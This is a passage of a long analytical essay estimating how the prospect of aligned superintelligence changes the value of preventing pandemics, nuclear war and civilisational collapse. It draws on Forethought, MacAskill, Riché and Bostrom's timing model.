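Expected Flourishing is then 95% × 1% + 5% × 19%, or 1.9%. The rescue is worth about a fifth of what the average of 10% suggested. (The discount is slightly larger if one starts from Flourishing given survival, as the model's definition requires. Well-run worlds survive more often, so that figure is 12%, and the rescue is worth about a sixth of it.)

Even though funders never find out which catastrophes they prevented, the discount applies if their work removes the same proportion of the risk in both worlds, because 95% of the prevented catastrophes are then in the badly run one. A measure that lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points in each world gets no discount, so its value per percentage point of risk removed is still 10%. A vaccine programme that only a competent government could run might work only in the well-run world, where each point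 is worth 19%. That world has less risk to remove, which in this example exactly offsets the higher value per point, so halving the risk in either world adds the same amount to the expected value of the future.

How far this applies to pandemics depends on how much more common they are in badly run worlds. The table holds the two levels of Flourishing fixed, keeps the risk in the well-run world at 2%, and varies the risk in the badly run world.

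| Risk in the badly run world | Chance that a rescued world is badly run | Its expected Flourishing | Value of the rescue compared with the simple estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50% | 10% | 100% |
| 4% | 67% | 7% | 70% |
| 10% | 83% | 4% | 40% |
| 38% | 95% | 1.9% | 19% |

A natural pandemic belongs near the top. A virus that jumps from bats to people reveals little about a society's values, although a failure to contain it reveals somewhat more. Engineered pandemics probably belong in the middle. Careless laboratories and hostile states are signs of bad government, but the danger also depends on how easy the biology makes it to produce a pathogen, and a lone attacker could strike even a well-run world. Nuclear war seems closer to the bottom.

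AI takeover might also belong near the bottom, if it mostly happens where developers race each other and ignore warnings. However, nobody knows how much ability a given amount of computation can produce. If it can produce a great deal, AI becomes dangerous faster, but the same computation could also support more value. MacAskill and Trammell suggest that a world that narrowly avoids takeover may therefore have more to gain, though they think this is the weaker of the two arguments. No similar argument obviously applies to pandemics, so their smaller discount has to come from a weaker link with bad government.

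All these discounts depend on a badly run world staying badly run through the transition. If Bostrom is right that survivors tend to correct their mistakes, the two worlds would end up with similar levels of Flourishing, and the discounts would be small.

### Estimates for 2027, 2035 and 2045

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) is a rare attempt to put numbers on all this. Its two authors, Mia and Will (presumably MacAskill), estimated the value of the future if AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They assumed that no AI takeover happens and that only near-best futures count. Such a future requires humanity to avoid four failures:

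- fewer than 20 people end up controlling nearly all the world's resources
- a war, pandemic or other catastrophe causes extinction or does lasting damage to civilisation within about a century
- nobody with good enough values has power
- people settle on the wrong values too early, or cannot strike bargains that let the good values flourish.

Each row below gives the chance of avoiding one failure, given that humanity has avoided those above it.

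| | Mia, 2027 | Mia, 2035 | Mia, 2045 | Will, 2027 | Will, 2035 | Will, 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Good enough values in power | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| No failure of reflection or bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
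| Value of the future | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.157 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

The bottom row is the product of the four rows above it. For 2045, Forethought published 0.14 for Mia and 0.043 for Will, but their inputs multiply to 0.157 and 0.042, so this table uses those figures.

Both authors think 2035 is the best of the three dates for the transition. A very early transition gives a small group in the United States more chance to seize power, while a late one gives China more chance to lead, and they both consider extreme concentration of power much more likely under Chinese dominance. They hold these views loosely, and wrote that they could easily have put 2027 first if they had made the estimates on a different day.

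The value of preventing a catastrophe is the product of every row except the second. For 2035, Mia's figures give 0.80 × 0.65 × 0.55 = 0.286, and Will's give 0.865 × 0.195 × 0.416 = 0.070. Raising the chance of avoiding catastrophe by one percentage point is therefore worth 0.29% of a near-best future on Mia's estimates and 0.07% on Will's, a roughly fourfold difference. They nearly agree about the chance of catastrophe. Most of the gap comes from the third row, where Mia's probability that people with good enough values will have power is more than three times Will's.

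If the chance of an AI takeover is 50%, cutting pre-transition risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth about 0.014% of the value of a near-best future on Mia's figures and 0.0035% on Will's. Both estimates are probably somewhat too high for a world that avoids catastrophe only because of the intervention, since the later rows describe worlds that avoided it without one.

Will attributes about half of his expected loss from catastrophes to extinction, and the rest to lasting damage and the risks of going through the transition again after a collapse. If extinction accounts for 1.5 of his three percentage points, a 0.1-point cut would also be a noticeable achievement, because it would remove a fifteenth of that loss. On his figures, eliminating every catastrophe in the second row would raise the value of the future by only 3%, the same gain as raising the chance of good enough values from 19.5%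 to 20.1%.

A later transition to superintelligence raises the chance of a nuclear conflict beforehand by more than it lowers the value of preventing one. At Aldred's rate of 0.5% a year, the chance of a nuclear conflict starting from the end of 2026 is about 4.4% by the end of 2035 and 9.1% by the end of 2045. If preventing a catastrophe were equally valuable in both cases, cutting the risk by a tenth would be worth about twice as much with the later transition. But each percentage point of catastrophe risk avoided is worth 1.7 times as much with a transition in 2035 as with one in 2045 on Mia's figures, and 1.6 times as much on Will's. Cutting the risk by a tenth is therefore worth only 20% to 30% more with the later transition, leaving aside any difference in the chance of a takeover.

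The estimates also show how easily a prevention policy could do more harm than good. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a strong world government that cuts the risk of extinction by bioterrorism from 1% to zero but makes the future 5% less valuable by entrenching authoritarian control. Such a government would save 1% of the future's expected value but lose 5%. The loss outweighs the gain whether Flourishing is 90% or 1%, because both are percentages of the same future's value.

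By the same arithmetic, a policy that cuts pre-transition risk by 0.1 percentage points has no net benefit if it also makes the future about 0.1% worse. On Mia's figures for 2035, raising the chance of extreme concentration of power from 20% to 20.1% would be enough to cancel the benefit. A global system for monitoring everyone who works in biology might raise it that much, but air filters and vaccine stockpiles are unlikely to.

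## What follows if humanity dies out or civilisation collapses

All the estimates so far assume that the future is worth nothing after a pre-transition catastrophe. In the general formula, this means setting V_E, the value of what happens after human extinction, to zero. But someone else might eventually build a good civilisation in humanity's place, and most pandemics and nuclear wars would leave survivors who could rebuild.

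### How permanent extinction is

Michelle Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, asked why people who care about the far future had shifted their focus from extinction to dangers such as extreme concentration of power. She thinks it is extremely hard to predictably affect the world trillions of years from now, because the effects of most actions fade within years or centuries. Human extinction seemed to her a clear exception because it is permanent, so preventing it this decade would continue to matter indefinitely.

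MacAskill replied to Hutchinson that if AI systems disempower humanity, they will almost certainly settle the stars themselves. If a biological catastrophe kills every human, another species will probably develop advanced technology while the Earth is still habitable. He therefore gave a probability of under 1% that an event by 2100 stops Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars. He gave a probability of over 50% to an event that meaningfully affects the long-term value of Earth's civilisation, though lower if people must also be able to predict the effect. Someone could accept the first figure and still agree with Ord that engineered pandemics pose a 1 in 30 existential risk to humanity this century, because the figure is not an estimate of human extinction.

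A reader, Jari, asked whether MacAskill's figure allowed for mirror life before human-level AI, or for new technologies that could make the world much easier to destroy. Mirror life means organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. Immune systems might not recognise mirror bacteria, which could then infect animals and plants as well as people. MacAskill's argument requires other species to survive. A virus that killed only humans would leave monkeys, elephants and crows, but mirror bacteria might leave little except microbes. Evolution took more than three billion years to get from microbes to humans, and the Earth probably has only one or two billion habitable years left.

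Another reader, Ben Millwood, doubted that preventing extinction has permanent effects, since it only delays extinction unless existential risk later falls to a very low level. Many people expect space settlement to reduce the risk that far, but Millwood pointed out that settlement might preserve ideas and social structures for as long as it preserves the species. If so, people could permanently affect those too, not just whether humanity survives. Hutchinson had already acknowledged part of this, writing that preventing extinction this decade would have no lasting effect if humanity died out a few decades later.

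Grilo compared preventing extinction to campaigning for the European Union's ban on battery cages for hens. Even if the ban lasts forever, he thinks an extra donation to the campaign would only bring cage-free housing forward by three to ten years, because it would have come eventually. The comparison is weaker for extinction, since no humans would be left to bring about the same outcome later, so it works only if something else would take humanity's place.

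### Two possible replacements

In their supplement on Surviving and Flourishing, MacAskill and Trammell describe two ways other intelligent life could take humanity's place. A nonhuman species on Earth could evolve higher intelligence and learn to build on what earlier generations knew, which they think is more likely than not if only humans die out. Or extraterrestrials could settle this part of the universe. They put the chance of that at about 50% if no intelligent life from Earth settles it first.

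The history of mammals gives some support to the first possibility. About 66 million years passed between the extinction of the large dinosaurs and the appearance of humans, and the Earth has time for several more such periods. But this evidence is weak, because people could only observe a planet on which intelligence had evolved, however rare such planets are.

The philosopher Andreas Mogensen raised a more specific doubt in *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), an online debate. He finds it reasonably plausible that evolution rarely produces cumulative technological culture like that of humans. If so, an engineered pandemic might be the main way the Earth could permanently lose intelligent life. In the same debate, MacAskill put the chance that Earth-originating intelligent life reaches a point of no return this century at 1% to 5%,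 higher than the figure he gave Hutchinson a year later.

Suppose that each of the two possibilities has an independent 50% chance, and that any replacement would have prospects as good as humanity's, which are worth about 500v in the running example. The chance that nobody replaces humanity is then 25%, so V_E is 375v and the stake is 125v. Cutting pre-transition extinction risk by 0.1 percentage points is therefore worth 0.125v, instead of the 0.5v it would be worth if there were no chance of replacement.

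Replacement makes preventing extinction less valuable in absolute terms, but it doesn't necessarily change the multiplier, so it doesn't by itself undermine the claim that aligned AI makes prevention more valuable. If no AI transition were possible for anyone, humanity's prospects would be worth 4v, and replacements with equally poor prospects would reduce the stake to 1v. The stake with a transition would still be 125 times as large.

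Alignment work keeps its full value in this example, because it improves futures in which humanity survives to the transition. Raising the chance of a good transition by 0.1 percentage points is still worth about 1v, but that is now eight times the value of an equal cut in extinction risk, up from twice the value.

The two possibilities are probably not independent. If technological intelligence is very unlikely to evolve, as Mogensen suspects, both a later Earth species and nearby aliens become less likely. If each has 50% odds and they are perfectly correlated, half the stake would remain instead of a quarter. But if the difficult step is the origin of life, which Earth has already passed, a later Earth species could be likely even if aliens are rare. In the extreme case, exactly one of the two would always appear and none of the stake would remain.

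Replacement would also take a long time. Bostrom estimates that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. By that estimate, a delay of 200 million years would reduce the future's value by less than a fifth. This lowers V_E somewhat, but most of the replacement argument still holds.

### How aliens change the calculation

The two kinds of replacement affect different terms in MacAskill and Trammell's model. If other species on Earth might build a civilisation, a pandemic that kills only humans does not guarantee a future of almost no value, so Surviving is higher than people usually assume. If aliens would otherwise use some of the resources humanity would use, part of the value humanity creates would have existed anyway, which lowers Flourishing.

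Suppose that, without humanity, aliens would use a fraction A of the resources humans would have used, and use them equally well. Humanity's expected contribution then falls from f to f(1 − A), because the aliens would have produced the rest. The supplement gives a smaller reduction, to f(1 − A/2). It assumes that the two civilisations would divide the contested resources evenly, and it subtracts what the aliens would lose to humans but not what humans would lose to the aliens. If A is one half, the corrected reduction is 50% instead of 25%.

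Maxime Riché goes further with the Existence Neutrality Hypothesis, the idea that little value would be lost if humanity never settled space. It combines the Civ-Saturation Hypothesis, that other civilisations would claim most of the resources anyway, with the Civ-Similarity Hypothesis, that they would create about as much value with each unit of resources as humanity would. Riché estimates that other civilisations would recover 84% of the resources, and uses a more speculative figure of 90% for the value they would create with each unit, relative to humanity. Together these imply that other civilisations would replace about 75% of the lost value, so preventing human extinction would keep only about a quarter of its usual value. In the running example, the 0.1-point cut is again worth about 0.125v, this time because of aliens alone.

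The 84% in Riché's *Other civilizations would claim 84% of our cosmic resources* comes from Tristan Cook's simulations of when civilisations appear and how they spread. Riché also gives a more conservative figure of 64%, based on a model by Lukas Finnveden. In that model, humanity would get about 5% of the reachable universe, and other civilisations would eventually claim 64% of that share if humanity didn't.

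Both estimates depend on decision theory. Under causal decision theory, people should judge an action by what it causes. Humanity can cause the most good in possible worlds where no other civilisation would settle the same space, so those worlds carry the most weight in the calculation. Riché finds that the saturation hypothesis is then mostly incorrect. Under evidential decision theory, people should also consider what their choices imply about the choices of their exact copies, which would exist somewhere in a large enough universe. More copies exist in worlds where civilisations are common, so those worlds carry more weight.

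Riché's analysis suggests that someone unsure between the two theories might still reach the evidential answer, because the number of copies could be enormous. He admits that this step isn't fully rigorous. It also lets a very large number outweigh ordinary uncertainty, as some arguments for astronomical value do, so anyone who distrusts those arguments should be just as wary of the 84%. Without such weighting, we may expect few aliens to replace humanity. Anders Sandberg, Ord and Eric Drexler found a large probability that there is little or no alien life, as Sandberg summarises in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*.

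For the second hypothesis, Riché relies on a "mediocrity principle". *The convergent path to the stars* argues that people should assume humanity and other civilisations would create similar value unless they have information that distinguishes humanity from the others. Predictions about the far future are so uncertain that humanity would have to look quite unusual to justify a different assumption.

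In the debate that Tremlett hosted, the grantmaker and philosopher Tyler John objected that he has some influence over what humans do but none over aliens. Riché answered that his hypothesis compares the average value of civilisations, not people's control over them. That is fair, but future efforts to improve humanity's prospects still affect the calculation. If later alignment work raised the chance of a good transition from 50% to 60%, humanity's prospects would be worth about 600v and, with V_E still at 375v, the stake would rise from 125v to about 225v. Preventing extinction and improving the future can therefore make each other more valuable.

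MacAskill raised the related objection that, if people can make Earth's future much better or worse, it seems arbitrary to assume that the average alien civilisation matches whatever future humanity currently expects. He would ask whether humanity is doing better or worse than a random civilisation. He also suggested that the possibility of aliens would reduce the value of preventing extinction at most tenfold. Riché agreed, except if another civilisation would soon appear on Earth or if life is much more common than currently estimated, perhaps because it can arise around long-lived red dwarf stars.

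Riché's 84% leaves out species that might later replace humanity on Earth. If there were also an independent 50% chance of such a species, with prospects equal to humanity's, the remaining stake would halve to about 62v and the 0.1-point cut would be worth about 0.06v. Even an eightfold discount leaves the cut worth well above the 0.004v it was worth without a transition or any possibility of replacement.

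### If the replacement is better or worse

A replacement's prospects may not be worth the same as humanity's. If the chance that some replacement appears is q, and its prospects are worth R times humanity's, the stake is (1 − qR) times its original value. The table uses q = 75%, from the worked example.

| Replacement's prospects compared with humanity's | Remaining stake | Value of a 0.1-point cut |
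|---|---|---|
| Worth nothing | 500v | 0.5v |
| Half as good | 312v | 0.31v |
| Equal | 125v | 0.125v |
| One third better | 0 | 0 |
| Twice as good | −250v | −0.25v |

The negative figure means that preventing human extinction would lower the expected long-run total. That conclusion requires great confidence in civilisations nobody has seen. It also ignores the deaths the catastrophe would cause, which many moral views treat as reason enough to prevent it.

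A replacement might do better than a civilisation that destroyed itself. For instance, alien settlers who reached this part of the universe would already have survived their own dangerous period. But they might be misaligned AI systems that had replaced the species that built them. A later Earth species would still have to survive pandemics, war and its own AI transition, and it might inherit a planet with fewer accessible fuels.

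The long-run value of preventing extinction also depends on the odds of alignment. If V_E stays at 375v and misaligned AI has no value, preventing extinction before the transition adds long-run value only if the transition has more than about a 38% chance of going well. Below that, humanity would be too likely to build an AI that took resources from a better replacement civilisation. Riché made a similar point in the debate, arguing that releasing misaligned AI would be strongly negative. He said that aliens or another species would be a fresh attempt at civilisation that might succeed in aligning its own AI, while a misaligned AI would not.

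If another civilisation is less likely to replace ours, or if V_M is positive, preventing extinction adds value at a lower chance of alignment. For example, if the chance of a replacement worth 500v is 20%, V_E is 100v, and preventing extinction adds value if the chance of alignment is above about 10%. So people can be quite pessimistic about AI without concluding that extinction would be an improvement.

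### Catastrophes that leave survivors

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that killing everyone would be much worse than killing 99% of people, because it would also prevent every future generation. This difference matters for nuclear war and pandemics because most of them would leave survivors. In an older statement of its views, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy judged that every potential global catastrophe it knew of, except perhaps advanced AI, was much more likely to cause a lesser disaster than outright extinction. It thought full recovery was considerably more likely than not, but not assured, partly because nobody fully understands what makes civilisation progress.

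In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?*, Luisa Rodriguez (2020) examined whether various catastrophes could cause a collapse that killed the remaining survivors fairly directly. Disasters tend to affect regions unevenly, and some places may escape largely unharmed, according to Wiblin and Harris's summary of her work in *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (2021). Her analysis suggests that as few as 300 people might be able to restore the population.

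Having many separate groups of survivors makes extinction much less likely if their fates are independent. If a catastrophe leaves 500 isolated groups, each with a 99% chance of dying out, the chance that they all die out is below 1%. But a severe nuclear winter could make farming impossible for all of them at once, and a pathogen might persist wherever people try to resettle. If there is a 10% chance of a condition that no group can survive, the chance of extinction is at least 10%, however many groups there are.

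Recovery could be slow. With population growth of 1% a year, 300 people would take about 1,700 years to become eight billion, or about 17,000 years at 0.1%. Such a delay would be terrible for many generations, but it would barely reduce the value of a future that could last millions of years. A preindustrial civilisation would also face very little existential risk from nature, about 1.7% over 17,000 years at Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000 per century.

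But a full recovery requires more than avoiding extinction for a few decades. Rodriguez did not try to estimate the chance of permanent technological stagnation or an unrecoverable dystopia after a collapse. *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* covers more stages, from a short-term struggle for survival through preindustrial and industrial stages and another time of perils to the settlement of other planets and stars. In its model, humanity can fall back to an earlier stage or go extinct along the way.

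A simpler model shows how much the chance of recovery matters. Suppose that each time civilisation reaches roughly its present level, it has an 80% chance of reaching the AI transition, a 15% chance of collapsing first, and a 5% chance of going extinct. After each collapse, it has a chance ρ of returning to its present level. If T is the chance of eventually reaching the transition from the present level, then

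T = 0.8 + 0.15ρT, so T = 0.8/(1 − 0.15ρ).

Immediately after a collapse, the chance of ever reaching the transition is ρT. The table compares this with the chance for a civilisation that would have reached the transition without the collapse. It leaves out the possibility that another species replaces humans.

| Chance of recovery after each collapse | Chance of eventually reaching the transition | Loss compared with extinction | Value of cutting the risk of collapse by 0.1 points |
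|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 89% | 11% | 0.06v |
| 80% | 73% | 27% | 0.14v |
| 50% | 43% | 57% | 0.28v |

Even if recovery is very likely, a collapse could contribute substantially to expected long-run losses. With a 95% chance of recovery, a collapse would account for about as much expected loss as extinction if it were 20 times as likely. With a 50% chance of recovery, it would only have to be about twice as likely.

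*Fruit-picking as an existential risk* argues that people should judge these disasters by how much they reduce the chance of eventually flourishing, which it defines as becoming stably interstellar, rather than only by the chance of recovery. One worry is that each civilisation uses up easily reached resources, leaving less for the next. In the simple model, if the chance of recovery is 95% after the first collapse but only 50% after every later one, the loss from the first collapse rises from 11% to 18%. But survivors might find useful materials in the ruins, such as refined metals, so depletion doesn't make every part of recovery harder.

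### Facing the transition again

If civilisation collapses before the AI transition and later recovers, humanity still has to solve the alignment problem only once. If the chance of successful alignment stays at 50%, the additional danger comes from having to recover and then survive nuclear weapons, engineered pandemics and other threats again.

A collapse after a successful transition could destroy much more value. Suppose civilisation has reached an aligned future worth 999v but then loses its AI systems and the knowledge needed to rebuild them. Even if it is certain to return to the transition, another attempt with a 50% chance of success is worth only about 500v, so the collapse would destroy about half the future's value. In the running example, a 10% chance of such a collapse would reduce V_A from 999v to about 950v. Preventing a catastrophe today would then be worth slightly less,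 because the future it protects would be less secure.

Whether a second attempt would be as likely to succeed depends on what survives. A collapse that kills most people will probably also kill most of the few researchers who understand how to align advanced AI. Solid-state drives can begin losing data after a few years without power, and survivors may lack the hardware to run old systems even if some files remain. People could preserve written explanations on paper or microfilm, but these might not replace the practical experience of a working research community.

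Forethought warns that a catastrophe that killed billions could also leave the survivors less democratic, less cooperative and less open to moral arguments. If these changes lowered the chance of a good transition from 50% to 40%, the loss from a collapse with a 95% chance of recovery would rise from 11% to 29% of the loss from extinction. More of the loss would then come from worse conditions at the next transition than from the risk of never reaching it.

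But the second attempt could also go better. Survivors might distrust powerful technologies, avoid an arms race, or have more time to study alignment before they reach advanced AI. Suppose civilisation has a 95% chance of recovering. If today's attempt has a 50% chance of success, the prospect of a second attempt would be worth more if that attempt had more than about a 53% chance of success. If today's chance were only 10%, the second attempt would need a chance of more than about 10.5%. Someone who is very pessimistic about current AI development could therefore doubt that a recoverable collapse would reduce the long-run value of the future.

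That doesn't make collapse desirable. A difference of a few percentage points in alignment risk can reverse the conclusion, and nobody can predict the chance of success centuries after a disaster nearly that precisely. Lost knowledge and damaged institutions are at least identifiable reasons to expect worse odds. The hope that survivors would be wiser is a poor reason to tolerate a pandemic or nuclear war that would kill billions.

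In Forethought's comparison of AI timelines, Will expected a 3% loss from non-AI catastrophes, half of it from effects other than extinction. The simple model gives a rough idea of how likely a collapse would have to be to produce that 1.5% expected loss. The chance would need to be about 13% if a collapse were 11% as bad as extinction, or about 2.6% if it were 57% as bad. A lower chance of collapse could produce the same loss if survivors were also likely to have worse values or institutions.

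Work that helps people recover can therefore be valuable even if it never prevents a disaster. Wiblin and Harris report that Rodriguez favours preserving knowledge and resources for survivors. If there is a 5% chance of collapse before the transition, and such preparations raise the chance of recovery from 80% to 95%, they are worth about 4v in the running example. That is as much as cutting extinction risk by 0.8 percentage points if nothing would replace humanity. A 15-point improvement would be a remarkable achievement, but even a one-point improvement would be worth about a quarter of a v.

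## The stakes for people alive today

People who die in a pandemic lose the rest of their lives even if civilisation recovers. If aligned superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing, someone who dies a year before it arrives might lose centuries of life instead of a few decades. Even people who give no weight to future generations would then have a reason to think the prospect of AI makes preventing catastrophes more valuable.

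Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when people alive today should want developers to launch superintelligence. He compares the launch to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal". The condition is ordinary mortality, and 170,000 people die every day. The paper takes a person-affecting perspective, which counts only the interests of existing people, so it leaves out the future generations whose loss dominated his *Astronomical Waste*. In the online discussion of the 2026 paper, Bostrom wrote that he wouldn't endorse this perspective all things considered, but thought it could be one part of a more plausible view.

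### How much AI risk the living should accept

Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average if nobody builds superintelligence. After a successful launch, everyone would face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, for as long as they lived. That gives an average of about 1,400 more years. An immediate launch with a probability x of killing everyone then raises life expectancy if

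(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below 97%. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the limit rises to 98.6%. If superintelligence adds only 20 years, making the average 60, the limit is 33%, or 67% if life is twice as good. Bostrom stressed in the discussion that these limits show when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable.

Developers could also wait while researchers make AI safer, but people would keep dying in the meantime. The table shows how long people alive today should want to wait if they care only about their expected years of life. "Safety progress" is the share of the remaining risk that a year of research removes.

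| Safety progress per year | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No wait | No wait | No wait | No wait | No wait |
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14 years | 31 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

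(The paper prints 14.3 years where the table has 31. A reader who recoded the model found the error, and Bostrom's formula confirms the correction.)

Long waits make sense only if the risk starts high and falls fairly slowly. If it falls quickly, a short wait removes most of it, and if it hardly falls, waiting achieves little. In this simplest version, the best time to launch is when the risk has dropped to

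(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, m₁ is the rate after it, and r is the continuous rate at which the risk falls. At 10% progress a year, that is a risk of about 19%.

A planner who cared only about humanity's survival would wait much longer. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) uses a background extinction risk of 0.1% a year and, again, 10% safety progress. Under those assumptions, it is best to wait until the risk from AI is about 1%. Individuals have much more to lose by waiting because their death rate is 25 times that background risk.

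Bostrom then adds three refinements. The first is a discount rate for people who simply care less about later years. At 3%, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth as much as a year now. The second is a better quality of life after the launch. The third is diminishing value, so that ten extra years matter more to someone who would otherwise live 30 years than to someone who would otherwise live 1,390. His main estimate of this effect comes from health economics and implies that doubling the amount of life makes it about 1.67 times as valuable.

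With 10% safety progress a year, each refinement changes the best waiting time as follows. Each row keeps the refinements above it.

| What the model includes | Starting risk 20% | 50% | 80% | Risk at launch if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19% |
| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years | 15% |
| Life twice as good afterwards | No wait | 6.7 years | 11.1 years | 25% |
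| Diminishing value of extra life | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years | 21% |

Bostrom doesn't give extra weight to the worse off in these tables, but he expects that doing so would favour an earlier launch. Old, sick and poor people have less to lose from a failed launch, and the old and sick are less able to wait for a safer one.

In another model, most of the useful delay comes after developers have a system ready, because researchers can then study the system itself. If the system is five years away, launching today would carry a 20% risk, and safety progress is 5% a year until the system is ready and briefly faster afterwards, the best pause is about nine months. Bostrom thinks new bioweapons or a major war could make the pause more dangerous. If the death rate doubled during the pause, the best length would be under four months.

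### Dying just before the transition

Bostrom uses these assumptions to study when to launch AI. He doesn't calculate what they imply for preventing pandemics or war, so the figures for prevention here are inferences. However, a reply that appears to be his in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* says that a large nuclear war or a severe engineered pandemic could be "devastating" for existing people even if humanity eventually recovered.

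Suppose someone with 40 years left has an even chance, at the AI transition, of living another 1,000 years or dying immediately. If they died just before the transition, they would lose an expected 500 years. Without a transition, they would lose 40 years by dying at the same time, so the prospect of AI makes their death 12.5 times as great a loss.

If a is the chance of a good transition and L is the years of life it would bring, this factor is aL/40. It exceeds 1 exactly when an immediate launch would raise life expectancy in Bostrom's simplest model. If L is 1,400 years, the prospect of AI makes an early death a greater loss unless the chance of disaster is above 97%.

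The table varies the assumptions. It treats every lifespan as an average with a constant yearly chance of death, as Bostrom does.

| Average years after a good transition | 10% chance it goes well | 50% | 90% | 50%, with a 1.5% discount rate | 50%, with a 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 1.4 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| 200 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 1.0 | 0.79 |
| 1,000 | 2.5 | 12.5 | 22.5 | 1.25 | 0.89 |
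| 10,000 | 25 | 125 | 225 | 1.3 | 0.91 |

Discounting almost eliminates the effect. At a 3% discount rate, an average of 40 years is worth about 18 undiscounted years, and an even chance of 1,000 years is worth about 16. Dying just before the transition is then a slightly smaller loss than dying in a world without one. At even odds, the ratio of the first loss to the second never rises above 0.92, however long life after the transition lasts, unless that life is also better. With 1,000 years, the ratio is 1.8 if life is twice as good and nearly 9 if it is ten times as good.

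On the paper's main settings, with 1,400 years of life twice as good, a 3% discount rate and diminishing value, the factor at even odds is only about 1.3. So a funder can't simply adopt Bostrom's model and multiply every life saved by 12.5, because that requires giving a year in the distant future the same weight as next year. Many philosophers do reject discounting wellbeing merely because it comes later, but the size of the factor depends heavily on that choice.

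The factor also varies with age. Without a transition, an 85-year-old with six years left loses a tenth as much by dying as a 20-year-old with sixty. If both would otherwise live to see an imminent transition, and each would then have a 50% chance of living 1,000 more years, both lose 500 expected years by dying. That is 83 times the normal loss for the older person and about eight times for the younger. A pandemic that mainly killed the old would then be almost as bad, per death, as one that killed the young. Giving priority to people with little time left would further increase the relative weight of older people's deaths.

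### Pandemics and wars that leave most people alive

In the long-term version of the argument, extinction is far worse than any disaster humanity recovers from. Most of that difference disappears if we count only people alive today. Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk from AI can be read as the expected share of the population that dies, so in his simplest model a certain loss of 5% of people is as bad as a 5% chance of losing everyone. The same calculation should apply to pandemics.

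Suppose a pandemic kills 5% of eight billion people just before the transition. The 400 million victims together lose an expected 200 billion years of life. In extinction, everyone alive would together lose four trillion, so the pandemic causes 5% of that loss even if civilisation recovers completely. If v is the value of eight billion people living through a century, the victims lose 0.25v, while existing people would lose 5v in extinction. In the long-term running example, the total loss from extinction is about 500v, so the victims' loss is only 0.05% of it.

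Cutting extinction risk by 0.1 percentage points saves an expected eight million existing people, which is worth 0.005v with the transition ahead and 0.0004v without it. The long-term version gives 0.5v for the same cut, a hundred times the 0.005v figure. A funder who counts only existing people gets the same 0.005v from lowering the chance of the 5% pandemic by two percentage points. If pandemics of that size are more than 20 times as likely as ones that cause extinction, which seems plausible, they account for most of the expected loss to existing people. The best programmes for this funder might then be those that stop ordinary outbreaks early, rather than bunkers or other protection against the most extreme cases.

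Delay also matters much more for existing people. Someone who expects the transition now can expect to live another 500 years on average. If a disaster postpones the transition by five years without changing its odds, that falls to about 446, because some people die while they wait. If a pandemic killed 5% of people and caused a five-year delay, the survivors would therefore lose about twice as many years in total as the dead. If civilisation collapsed and took five centuries to recover, nobody now alive would benefit from the recovery. Delay would do less harm, or even be beneficial, if researchers used the time to make AI safer.

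An early transition therefore reduces the value of prevention less than Aldred's calculation suggests. For people alive today, removing a tenth of the nuclear danger is worth about 70% as much if the transition comes in 15 years as it is if the transition comes in 50. The figure is 70% rather than a third because fewer of them would die of ordinary causes before the earlier transition.

The argument favours preventing other deaths too. If AI makes it 12.5 times as bad for someone to die in a pandemic next year, it does the same for an otherwise similar person who dies of malaria or in a car crash. Ordinary causes kill 170,000 people a day, so in six and a half years they kill as many people as the 5% pandemic would. If the pandemic has a 10% chance of happening before the transition, its expected toll is 40 million, or about eight months of ordinary deaths. Pandemic prevention may still be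 cheaper per life saved, but the size of the stake is no reason to prefer it to medicine or alignment work. Raising the chance of a good transition by 0.1 percentage points is worth 0.01v to existing people, twice as much as an equal cut in extinction risk, which is the same ratio as in the long-term running example.

### Whether people would get the extra years

Nobody has shown that ageing is reversible in humans, or how quickly superintelligence could reverse it. When a reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that the 1,400-year figure looked arbitrary, Bostrom agreed that he had picked it "somewhat arbitrarily", to illustrate how much AI risk is compatible with a longer life expectancy. The paper calls the figure conservative because superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections, or allow people to make backup copies of their minds. But it would be conservative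 only if ageing could be stopped.

Suppose a good transition has a 10% chance of giving people 1,000 more years of life, and otherwise gives them 60. At even odds of alignment, the prospect of AI then multiplies the expected loss from an early death by about 1.9. If the chance of 1,000 years is only 1%, the factor falls to 0.87, so the prospect of AI makes the loss slightly smaller. A small chance of very long lives therefore raises the stake less than a small chance of lasting safety, where 1% was enough to triple it, because 1,000 years is only 25 times an ordinary remaining life.

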